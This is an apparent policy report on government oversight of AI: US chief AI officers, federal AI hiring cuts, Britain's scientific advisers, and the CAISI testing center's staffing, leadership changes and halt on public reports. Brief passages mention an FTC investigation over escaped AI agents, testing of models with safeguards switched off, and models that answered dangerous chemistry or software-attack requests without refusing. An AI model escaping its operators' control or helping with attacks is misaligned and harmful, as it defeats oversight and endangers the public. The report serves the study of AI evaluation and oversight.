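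CAISI also depends more than the FAA on what companies choose to share, because companies don't have to give it access. It has an advantage in testing, because testers with access to a model can run it thousands of times themselves, whereas the FAA relies on the manufacturer for most test data. But they may have only weeks to test it, while the FAA had more than five years after Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to discover what MCAS did.

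The conflict of interest among Boeing's representatives carries over to AI more easily, because it doesn't depend on how mature the tests are. The outside auditors whom the White House wants AI developers to hire would have a similar problem if the developers chose and paid them. An auditor who found something alarming would need a direct way to tell the government and some protection from losing the contract for doing so.

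## Chief AI officers, agency technologists and Britain's chief scientific advisers

The FAA built its engineering staff over decades of work with one industry. Most government departments have no comparable staff for AI, although they already use it to process benefit claims, support police investigations and help doctors. One remedy is to put a senior specialist in every department and link the specialists through a central head or council. The United States has done this for AI since 2024, and Britain has done it for science in general for much longer.

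### The powers of a chief AI officer

In March 2024, under President Biden, the Office of Management and Budget gave every federal agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer. Its memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), made the officer responsible for advising the agency's head, keeping an inventory of its AI systems and managing their risks. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 but kept the officers, the inventories and a council where the officers meet. The new memo changed the tone more than the duties, and the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

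This was less of a reversal than it sounds, because the 2024 memo had also told the officers to advocate for AI inside their agencies and in public. Under both presidents, each officer has had to promote AI and police its use. Those duties conflict when, for example, a system saves money but makes mistakes about people.

The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires an agency to test such a system before using it and to assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must then sign to accept the remaining risk.

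The chief AI officer can decide at any time that a system is high-impact, which makes these rules apply to it. The officer can also waive a rule for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work, and can revoke the waiver later. If a high-impact system breaks the rules without a waiver, the agency must stop using it.

The memo doesn't expressly give the officer a veto, however. The agency has the duty to shut down a system, and a more junior official can accept the risk. An officer who objected to a system that the department's leaders wanted would probably have to persuade the deputy secretary, who chairs the AI board at each large department. The earlier rules gave the officer slightly more control, because either the officer or an advisory board had to carry out the independent review, as Langevin (2026) points out in *Who Governs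 Government AI?*.

The tests may also depend on the company selling the system. An agency that can't see the code, model or data may query the system itself, or it may send test data to the company and receive the results. The second method risks information capture because the company is testing its own product. Contractors helped develop 72 percent of the fully deployed systems whose origins agencies disclosed, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

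### Officers with other jobs

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 71 of the 80 chief AI officers whom agencies had publicly named as of October 2024 also held another post. Most often, the officer was already the agency's chief information officer, who runs its computer systems. Only the Justice Department had brought in someone from outside government, a professor of computer science and public affairs. Just over half of the 80 had worked in technology outside government, but few of them in AI. One officer told the researchers that the council of chief AI officers knew too little about AI.

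There are good reasons to combine the jobs. An existing official knows the agency's systems and can start at once, and a small agency may not have enough AI work to occupy someone full-time. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats*, Nick Hart of the Data Foundation says the data and AI posts are combined because both are fairly new. But in a large department, AI can crowd out an official's other duties. Eric Hysen, who combined the jobs at the Department of Homeland Security, was spending more than half his time on AI, according to Axios' *Federal agencies tap chief AI officers* (2024). The arrangement persisted under Trump. In March 2026 Langevin described some officers who had dedicated staff and others who combined AI with unrelated duties and had little support.

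Agencies outside the Defense Department that requested money for their chief AI officers in fiscal 2025 asked for an average of $270,000, Wang and colleagues found, enough for perhaps one or two specialists. The Defense Department asked for $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer, but this covered both oversight and a large program to develop and use AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that a separate Pentagon office, charged since 2022 with overseeing the military's responsible use of AI, had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026.

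Chief AI officers don't seem to use the post mainly as a route into the AI industry. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former officers and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. This is reassuring about career officials but less so about people who came from a supplier. The Chief AI Officers Council's page, *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council*, lists Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, as the council's leader. *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026) reports that he announced in July 2026 that he was returning to Palantir, a software company that sells heavily to the government. His return doesn't show that he favored Palantir while in office.

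### Whether the officers restrain their agencies

Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times as many as in 2023, and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Brookings found that agencies had not reported some of the required information about how they were managing the risks for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already in use. Agencies had until April 2026 to document their safeguards, so some of the gaps may have been unfinished work rather than serious failures of oversight, and the 2026 inventory will be a fairer test.

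The classifications give some reason for concern. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies removed 32 systems from the category with the strictest rules, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the agency said that the system's output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. That could be true of a system that ranks threats for an FBI agent to read, but an agent with too little time may follow the ranking anyway. Agencies kept that strict classification for 85 percent of the earlier cases that Brookings could match, so they weren't generally using the new memo to escape the rules.

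A chief AI officer would show independence more clearly by stopping a system that the agency wanted to use. The inventories don't record who won such arguments. The main job of most officers is probably to help their agencies adopt AI, because agency leaders and the White House ask them to. Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, describes the Trump administration's approach as focused on faster adoption and expects uneven results across agencies.

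Helping an agency adopt AI is a useful service that can require independent judgment. An officer who recognizes that a product is useless saves money and may protect the public. But even a skilled officer needs other people to monitor a system once it is running. By October 2026, an Agriculture Department technology official was calling it "untenable" to keep a human involved in the department's use of AI after staff cuts, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

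### The hiring drive and the dismissals

Biden's October 2023 order on AI had also started a drive to hire specialists. The government expected about 250 by the summer of 2024 and planned to hire 500 more by September 2025. Agencies advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills in 2024, up from 184 in 2021. The 2024 listings were only about 8 percent of the technical jobs they advertised that year. The drive brought in at least 200 experts, by Langevin's count.

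New federal employees serve a probationary period, up to three years in some agencies, during which managers can dismiss them more easily. Many of the AI specialists were still on probation when the Trump administration began mass dismissals in February 2025. About a quarter of all the AI-specific job listings since 2016 dated from 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation.

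That September, a federal judge ruled that the government's personnel office had unlawfully directed agencies across the government to dismiss probationary workers, but he did not order the agencies to take them back. Placement inside a line agency gave the newest specialists almost no protection from sudden political changes, though it is supposed to protect experts from them.

On March 1, 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, closed its 18F technology team. Since 2014, other agencies had paid 18F to improve their websites and software and to help them buy technology without depending entirely on contractors. Its last projects included Direct File, a free service for filing federal tax returns. The GSA called the team's work noncritical, but 18F's clients lost people who could tell them whether a contractor's product was any good.

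The White House turned the US Digital Service into a base for DOGE. It dismissed about 40 of the service's staff in February 2025, and 21 others resigned later that month. Across the federal government, 317,000 employees left during 2025, but agencies were also hiring, so the workforce shrank by about 250,000. Nobody appears to know how many of those who left were AI specialists.

| Program or team | Planned | In place | Lost |
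|---|---|---|---|
| AI hiring drive, 2023 to 2025 | About 250 by summer 2024, then 500 more | At least 200 hired | No reliable count |
| Homeland Security's AI Corps | 50 | No current count | Deep cuts in 2025 |
| US Digital Service | No hiring target for AI | Became part of DOGE | About 40 dismissed and 21 resigned in February 2025 |
| 18F | No hiring target for AI | Closed | The whole team, in March 2025 |
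| Tech Force | 1,000 in the first group | About 500 in November 2026 | First two-year terms end in 2028 |

### Tech Force

The administration launched Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career engineers into agencies for two years. The program had 10 people at work in May 2026, about 60 in June and about 500 by November 17, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, who runs the personnel office and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, said the program was "going really well". If hiring continues at its summer and fall pace, Tech Force will reach 1,000 people in the spring of 2027.

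Some of the delay came from old problems. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained that it took too long to get new people started. Pete Waterman, who runs the program that approves cloud services for federal use, wrote on LinkedIn that the legal preference for veterans made Tech Force hiring difficult. He was temporarily put on administrative leave for the post, which may discourage other officials from discussing such problems in public.

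Tech Force replaces some of the staff the government lost, but not their experience. A young engineer can build a useful tool in two years, but will rarely have the standing to tell a department's leaders not to buy something. More than 20 technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, have agreed to support the program and to consider its graduates for jobs. This may attract better applicants, but an engineer assessing one of these companies' products may also hope to work there in a year or two.

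Newhouse (2026) reports in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* that Representative James Walkinshaw introduced a bill in November 2026 to give fixed-term technologists a faster path to permanent posts. But permanent openings are scarce. The government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026.

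### Technologists on enforcement cases

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, created an Office of Technology in February 2023 to support its investigations with embedded experts. The office began with about a dozen technologists in an agency of more than 1,000 employees. They help lawyers decide which records to demand from a company, interpret the code or data it hands over, and draft orders that engineers can carry out.

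The technologists' influence is visible in the case of Chegg, an online education company. Chegg had suffered several data breaches, some of which began when employees fell for fraudulent emails. In 2018 a former contractor used a shared login to reach data on about 40 million customers. The FTC's final order, in January 2023, was more specific than a general instruction to improve security. It required employees to use a login method that resists fraudulent emails and ruled out codes sent by text message, which an attacker can trick someone into handing over. The following month the agency's technologists explained publicly why its recent orders contained this requirement.

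The order predates the new office by a few weeks, but technologists were already working at the agency. The FTC doesn't publish who proposed each clause, so their influence has to be inferred from the detail of the order and the technologists' later explanation. That is still stronger evidence than most chief AI officers can offer. The order required the company to change a specific practice, and a lawyer without technical help would probably have asked for something vaguer.

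An embedded expert still can't decide what the agency does. In 2024 the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake product reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025, when he was chairman, the commission set the order aside, citing Trump's AI Action Plan. The facts about how the tool worked hadn't changed. Ferguson argued that the tool also had lawful uses and that the FTC shouldn't punish a company merely because customers might misuse its product. Commissioners are entitled to make that legal and political judgment, and technologists couldn't have settled it for them.

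### Britain's scientific advisers

Britain appointed its first chief scientific adviser for the whole government, Solly Zuckerman, in 1964. Today the person in that post advises the prime minister and cabinet and leads the Government Office for Science. Each main department also has its own adviser, usually an academic who serves for about three years and may keep a university post. The departmental advisers work for their departments but meet regularly under the government adviser, who can challenge a department's evidence but cannot overrule the department.

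The network expanded in the 2000s, partly because of BSE, or mad cow disease. Vets identified the disease in British cattle in 1986. In 1989 a group of scientists advised that the risk to humans was remote, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new human brain disease, which eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

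In 2000, a public inquiry led by the judge Nicholas Phillips concluded that the government hadn't lied, but had been so worried about public alarm that it gave too much reassurance. Officials had treated the 1989 report as settled instead of examining its reasoning. The inquiry therefore recommended that departments keep enough expertise of their own to understand and evaluate outside scientists' advice, and that they be open about uncertainty.

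The agriculture ministry had been responsible for both the farming industry and food safety, a combination similar to the chief AI officers' duty to promote and police AI. Yet the inquiry found that the ministry had not deliberately favored producers over consumers. Even an agency that industry has not captured can fail to protect the public because its officials believe a reassuring report. A chief AI officer who knows little about AI could make the same mistake with a supplier's test results.

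### Access to ministers

A department that employs a scientist may still ignore the advice. In February 2012 the House of Lords science committee reported that departmental scientific advisers varied too much in their authority and access to ministers. It recommended that every adviser have direct access to ministers and a seat on the department's board. The committee also wanted advisers to come from outside the civil service, because outsiders would bring scientific standing and find it easier to challenge colleagues.

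The committee had a recent example of the risk in challenging ministers. In 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chairman of the government's advisory council on drugs after Nutt publicly criticized its policy on cannabis. Nutt wasn't a departmental chief scientific adviser, but the dispute worried scientists across the advisory system. In 2010 the government issued principles in response that protected advisers' academic freedom but confirmed that ministers could reject their advice. An adviser with an outside job, as Richard Garwin had under Nixon, can risk using that freedom, while a career official may be more cautious.

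Britain had prominent scientific advisers, but the Covid-19 public inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that before the pandemic ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not challenged it enough. It also found that advisers lacked the freedom to express dissenting views and that the whole system had prepared mainly for influenza. The inquiry recommended bringing in outsiders to challenge prevailing assumptions. A network of advisers who meet every week can pass on warnings quickly, but its members may also come to overlook the same risks.

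The inquiry's second main report, in November 2025, praised the emergency scientific committee, which the government's chief scientific adviser helped to lead, for producing good advice very quickly. It found that ministers had weakened this advice by not stating their aims clearly. Scientists could estimate how many infections a restriction would prevent, but they couldn't say how many lost jobs or school days were acceptable. By claiming to be "following the science", ministers obscured their own responsibility for deciding that.

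Sometimes ministers didn't ask at all. In the summer of 2020 the Treasury subsidized restaurant meals through a scheme called Eat Out to Help Out. Patrick Vallance, then chief scientific adviser, testified that he had not known about it before the announcement. Although he was one of the best-known scientists in the country and was advising the prime minister constantly, his position gave him no right to see another department's plan, even one that obviously affected the spread of the virus.

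British advisers generally have more scientific standing than American chief AI officers, and more freedom to disagree. But they have less formal control over whether a particular system is used. No general rule requires a department's scientific adviser to approve its AI, while a chief AI officer at least has to sign a waiver. The American arrangement might work better with more advisers like Britain's, provided it kept the officers' power to demand an assessment.

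### How far these networks reach frontier AI

The American memos cover AI that agencies use. Both exclude rules for AI outside the government, the development of general testing standards, and AI in national security systems. Under the memos, a chief AI officer can therefore ask whether a frontier model is reliable enough to help with disability claims, but cannot decide whether its developer may release it. CAISI does the relevant testing, and it has also lost staff.

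Purchasing gives the officers some indirect influence over developers. If several large departments refused to buy a model without better evidence of its safety, the developer would have a reason to provide that evidence. The council could coordinate such a demand, but its members are under instructions to remove barriers to AI, and even the best-informed of them might know less about the model than the developer's sales engineers.

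The FTC can find out more because it can compel companies to produce documents. Its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over escaped AI agents directly concerns frontier AI, and technologists could help establish what the companies knew. But consumer protection law gives the agency less power to act before something goes wrong, and doesn't let it license models. Investigating past incidents also wouldn't necessarily show the government whether the next model is safe.

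Britain's Government Office for Science contributed to the early debate in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, by publishing a paper on the future risks of frontier AI with several scenarios for 2030. But the government had already given the job of examining actual models to a separate taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute. Vallance now has a direct role as chair of the prime minister's AI Taskforce, but his authority there comes from a new appointment rather than from the network he used to lead.

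Departmental scientists could be more useful on questions that depend on knowledge outside computing. The Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser can draw on government laboratories that study chemical and biological weapons. A specialist there may be able to tell whether instructions produced by a model would work or omit a crucial step, when an AI researcher could not. The testers would still need to show the specialist the model's answers before the government decided what to do about the model.

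## The US government's AI testing center in the Commerce Department

CAISI employs biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists alongside its AI researchers. The Commerce Department created the center in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The department put it inside NIST, which writes technical standards but doesn't regulate companies. Developers risked less by showing unreleased models to NIST than to an agency that could fine them, but NIST couldn't demand to see the models.

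### Two renamings and no statute

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be "limited by these standards". The institute's guidelines had been voluntary, so they had placed few limits on companies. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the center would stay in the agency and serve as industry's main point of contact with the government.

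The center's priorities changed more than its location. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The first three concern American competitiveness, and testing for dangerous abilities fits under the last two.

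The administration renamed it again in 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the center studies only machines far more capable than people. The exact date is unclear, but NIST had retitled its 2017 general page on AI *Super intelligence* by September 30, and Reuters was using the center's new name by October 12. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the center as industry's contact point.

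The administration could make these changes without Congress because no statute sets out the center's duties. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that no law requires federal agencies or AI companies to act on the center's findings.

### Money and staff

Transformer puts CAISI's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, which includes $10 million from Congress and part of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government fund for modernizing technology. The British institute gets roughly six times as much if the loan is counted and eight times as much if it isn't. At the AI industry's median pay for software engineers, $15 million would pay for about 30 people and leave nothing for computers.

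CAISI pays government salaries, so it can afford more people than that, but it is still small. Transformer reported that the British institute had more than three times its staff. According to NIST, the center works in small teams in Washington and San Francisco and employs only US citizens. Its researchers have a strong reputation. In the summer of 2026 they included Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

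CAISI's workload is large for its size. In December 2025 it was expanding to carry out 17 tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. Even with the loan, it had less than $1 million per task, and it invited guest researchers and nonprofits to help stretch its budget.

According to Transformer, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a legal basis could not offer it more than $20 million a year, because a House rule held his committee to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Obernolte said he withdrew his amendments because of uncertainty about the right figure, but the ceiling may have mattered more.

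### Access to the companies' models

CAISI's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue in revised form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On May 5, 2026, the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

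Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with weakened safeguards or none. This helps because a model with working safeguards may refuse a dangerous request, and the refusal doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through a taskforce that CAISI convenes, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. The center can therefore bring weapons scientists and AI researchers together, which few White House offices could do on their own.

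The companies can still decide what to show, and they can leave. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explaining why, Transformer reported. This left outsiders with less information about what the companies had promised.

CAISI also relies on companies to build some of its tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services, published DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test that it had developed with the center. The questions cover topics with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier models, and even those that identified a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

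The government chose the subject, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government should interpret the results and make the decisions. That is a sensible division of labor. But Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. CAISI would have to make sure Meta couldn't see secret test questions before the government tested Meta's models.

### A published evaluation of DeepSeek

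Most of CAISI's work on unreleased models stays private, so its public reports on Chinese models are the best guide to its methods. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, a free-to-download model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind.

The testers used nine sets of problems in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They had committed to their overall set of tests in advance, so they couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. Two of the nine, an abstract reasoning test and CAISI's own PortBench, were not public. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language. Private tests are important because a developer may have trained its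 model, even by accident, on the answers to public ones.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud processors with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, which makes it less likely that the gap came from running the model badly. The results varied greatly by field:

| Test | Task | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
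| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | All nine tests combined | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

To calculate the overall score, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is:

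p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI found the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, weighting the five fields equally. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 400-point lead in ability means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, or about 14 times the odds, so it should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

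The eight-month estimate depends on the choice of tests. The models scored almost the same in mathematics, where both solved nearly every problem, so most of the gap comes from hacking, software and abstract puzzles. Someone mainly interested in science or mathematics could reasonably say that DeepSeek had nearly caught up. Outsiders also can't reproduce the PortBench result because its problems are secret.

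Still, the evaluation was careful, and it included findings that were inconvenient for American companies. For example, V4 Pro was cheaper to run than its closest American competitor, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of the seven tests CAISI used to compare costs. But CAISI didn't need special access for this evaluation, because anyone could download the model. A university with enough computing power could have done much of the same work. CAISI's unique contribution is testing unreleased American models, and the public has seen little of that work.

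### The directors

| Director | Earlier work | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Economic adviser in the Biden White House | February 2024 | February 2025 |
| Collin Burns | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | April 20, 2026 | April 23, 2026 |
| Chris Fall | Head of the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Arvind Raman, acting | Dean of engineering at Purdue University | July 2026 | Still acting in November 2026 |

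EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a profile on a website about AI risk, mentions Kelly's appointment. She left soon after Trump took office and later joined Anthropic. The Trump administration was much less comfortable with a move from Anthropic to the government.

Burns started work on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the Post reported that he was pushed out because the White House had discovered he used to work for Anthropic. The Pentagon had recently declared the company a risk to its supply chain after a dispute over military use of its models.

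The Commerce Department's account was milder. Mitchell reported that the department had picked Fall while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said Commerce had decided to move in a different direction. Both accounts can be true, since someone in the first week of a government job is usually still onboarding. Only the Post's account explains why the department changed its mind.

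The appointment raised a legitimate concern, because Burns would have been judging his most recent employer's models, and a director who stayed out of everything involving Anthropic would have missed much of that spring's most important work. But the administration kept Christiano, who had worked for OpenAI. The comparison isn't exact, because Christiano had left OpenAI years earlier and didn't run the center, but it suggests that the administration objected to Burns's connection with Anthropic in particular, not to industry experience in general. On the available evidence, politicization describes his removal better than protection against capture does.

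Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A temporary appointment seems plausible for an emergency replacement, although the department's April announcement had not described it that way. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks of the resignation, but in November it still hadn't, according to ABC News. Raman, whose appointment to lead NIST was announced in NIST (2026), had to run the center as well as the rest of the agency.

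CAISI had three heads in about three months, but its testing continued. Its staff finished one major assessment of a Chinese model on July 8, shortly before Fall left, and worked on another with their British counterparts later that month. The turnover probably hurt the center in other ways, because an acting director with another full-time job has less time to persuade a reluctant company to share a model or to make sure that a cabinet secretary reads the results.

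### The halt to public reports

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Trump's June executive order on model testing. CAISI could continue testing and share its findings within the government. The instruction came amid growing concern that models like Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account.

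Some administration officials disagreed with the new arrangements because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger center a week earlier, which makes it harder to argue that the whole industry wanted to silence the testers. But a company might also like a stronger center that depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

Within weeks, on June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, supported the administration's work on cybersecurity but asked it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He sent only a copy to Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI.

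On August 13 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the halt, the removal of Burns and Fall, and the missing web pages. Khanna (2026) also asked why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the center to study this and publish its findings "as appropriate". The June halt can't fully explain the omission, because the DeepSeek report of May 1 had no section on propaganda either. CAISI may have had too few staff, or officials may have lost interest in the subject.

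That same month, other members of Congress asked how the administration had decided to restrict access to a model. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requests an unclassified answer within 30 days, with secret material in an annex if necessary. The same arrangement could work for CAISI's reports.

The center has continued to publish some research, although ABC News described it as having stopped. NIST's publication list includes assessments of two newer models from the Chinese company Z.ai, a joint study with Britain of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. Even before June, the center's public assessments under the CAISI name had mostly covered Chinese models. The halt therefore seems to have prevented new reports on American models more than it ended an established series of them.

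The first Z.ai report also weakens the argument that security required silence. CAISI (2026) released it on July 17, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. The center found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the American frontier overall but only about four months behind in hacking. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), adds that the model never refused to help in ten tests that involved writing attacks on software. CAISI published this information even though it could help someone looking for a hacking assistant.

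CAISI also included some results for American models, so the administration didn't treat all test results for powerful American models as secret. On a test of how far a model can exploit flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. CAISI had tested a version of Mythos that the public couldn't use, with some of its safeguards switched off.

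CAISI may have had a good reason to publish more about Chinese models than American ones. American companies share confidential information with the center and might stop if it published that information, while Chinese companies that release their models for download have no such leverage. But officials who simply wanted to embarrass a rival and spare companies at home would also have published more about Chinese models, so it's impossible to tell from the center's published list which motive prevailed.

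### The shift toward the White House

The White House's role in running CAISI began well before the October plan. Reuters' account suggests that Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center around April, when the White House removed Burns. By June Cairncross was helping to decide what CAISI could publish, and Budd knew to write to him.

CAISI was part of a line agency throughout. Its place in NIST gave it technical colleagues and a good reputation with companies, but it didn't stop the White House from removing a director or halting publication. A statute might have helped, but not one that only confirmed CAISI's existence. Congress could, for example, give the director a fixed term or require the center to publish reports after removing dangerous details.

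Under the October plan, the three senior officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In a November Associated Press account, two former government officials said the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

By early December it was not publicly clear whether the three officials had moved. The center was still in NIST, which was inviting comments on the draft guidance until February 22, 2027. This suggests that the center's leaders increasingly answer to the White House while its technical work remains at Commerce. That arrangement could leave the testers with two sets of managers who disagree.

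Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI. The House bill would commission a study of moving it out of NIST, to another part of Commerce or to a separate agency within the department. Lawmakers have also discussed the departments of Energy, Defense and State, Transformer reported. They worry that Commerce's mission to promote economic growth conflicts with testing for danger. Energy has nuclear weapons scientists and supercomputers, so it could offer the testers more practical help than the White House, but it would probably be further from the president's decisions.

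### Coordination or suppression

The White House's complaint about poor coordination is credible. Commerce hired a director whom the White House rejected within four days. The June order apparently duplicated some of CAISI's work, and the center's tests had little influence when the government restricted Anthropic's models that month, according to Transformer. Officials closer to the decision might at least have been heard. Supporters of the shift also hope more attention from the president will bring more money.

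But Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to manage the center for about six months when the White House made this complaint, so they shared responsibility for any poor coordination during that time. Having several managers may have been part of the problem, and moving three people wouldn't solve it unless someone also settled who was in charge.

The halt gives the critics reason to fear suppressed findings, since a White House official helped impose it and it continued past the early implementation of the June order. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. Softening a report would be a worse abuse than delaying one, because readers would trust a wrong result.

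The clearest evidence would be the testers' drafts, the final versions and any messages explaining the changes. It would support the security explanation if a manager had removed instructions that could help an attacker, and the critics if a manager had described a serious weakness as minor to please a company. The Commerce Department's inspector general could request such records from CAISI but has no authority over the White House, so moving the center's leaders there could keep the inspector general from obtaining some of this evidence.

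The Journal reported that the pause would last while the administration carried out the June order. The security explanation will look stronger if CAISI resumes publishing on American models once the new classified testing process works, even with details removed. If it continues to publish only on Chinese models, officials will need another reason. It would be especially suspicious if officials released bad results for Anthropic while withholding similar ones for companies on better terms with the president.

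The best evidence for the coordination argument would be a decision that changed because a test result arrived in time. Dated briefing papers could show this, even if they stayed classified and only congressional committees saw them. A larger budget would be weaker evidence, because the White House could fund the center generously and still ignore it.

British findings may offer a way to check CAISI's reports without American records. Britain's institute tests many of the same models and sometimes works directly with CAISI, as it did on Kimi K3. If the British repeatedly found serious weaknesses that CAISI's reports on the same versions left out, Congress would have good reason to ask for the drafts. A single disagreement wouldn't prove much, since the two teams might have used different tests or had different access.

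## Who advised and who decided in two US government actions of 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models three days after their release. In December it urged the operators of its most sensitive computer systems to replace their cryptography sooner, after Anthropic and OpenAI had privately reported weaknesses. Companies supplied the first evidence in both cases. The government employed people who could check that evidence, but it isn't clear that anyone consulted them before the June decision.

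### Executive Order 14409

On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on voluntary model reviews, which he had shelved in May. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives most of the work to three agencies: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

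| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and NIST |
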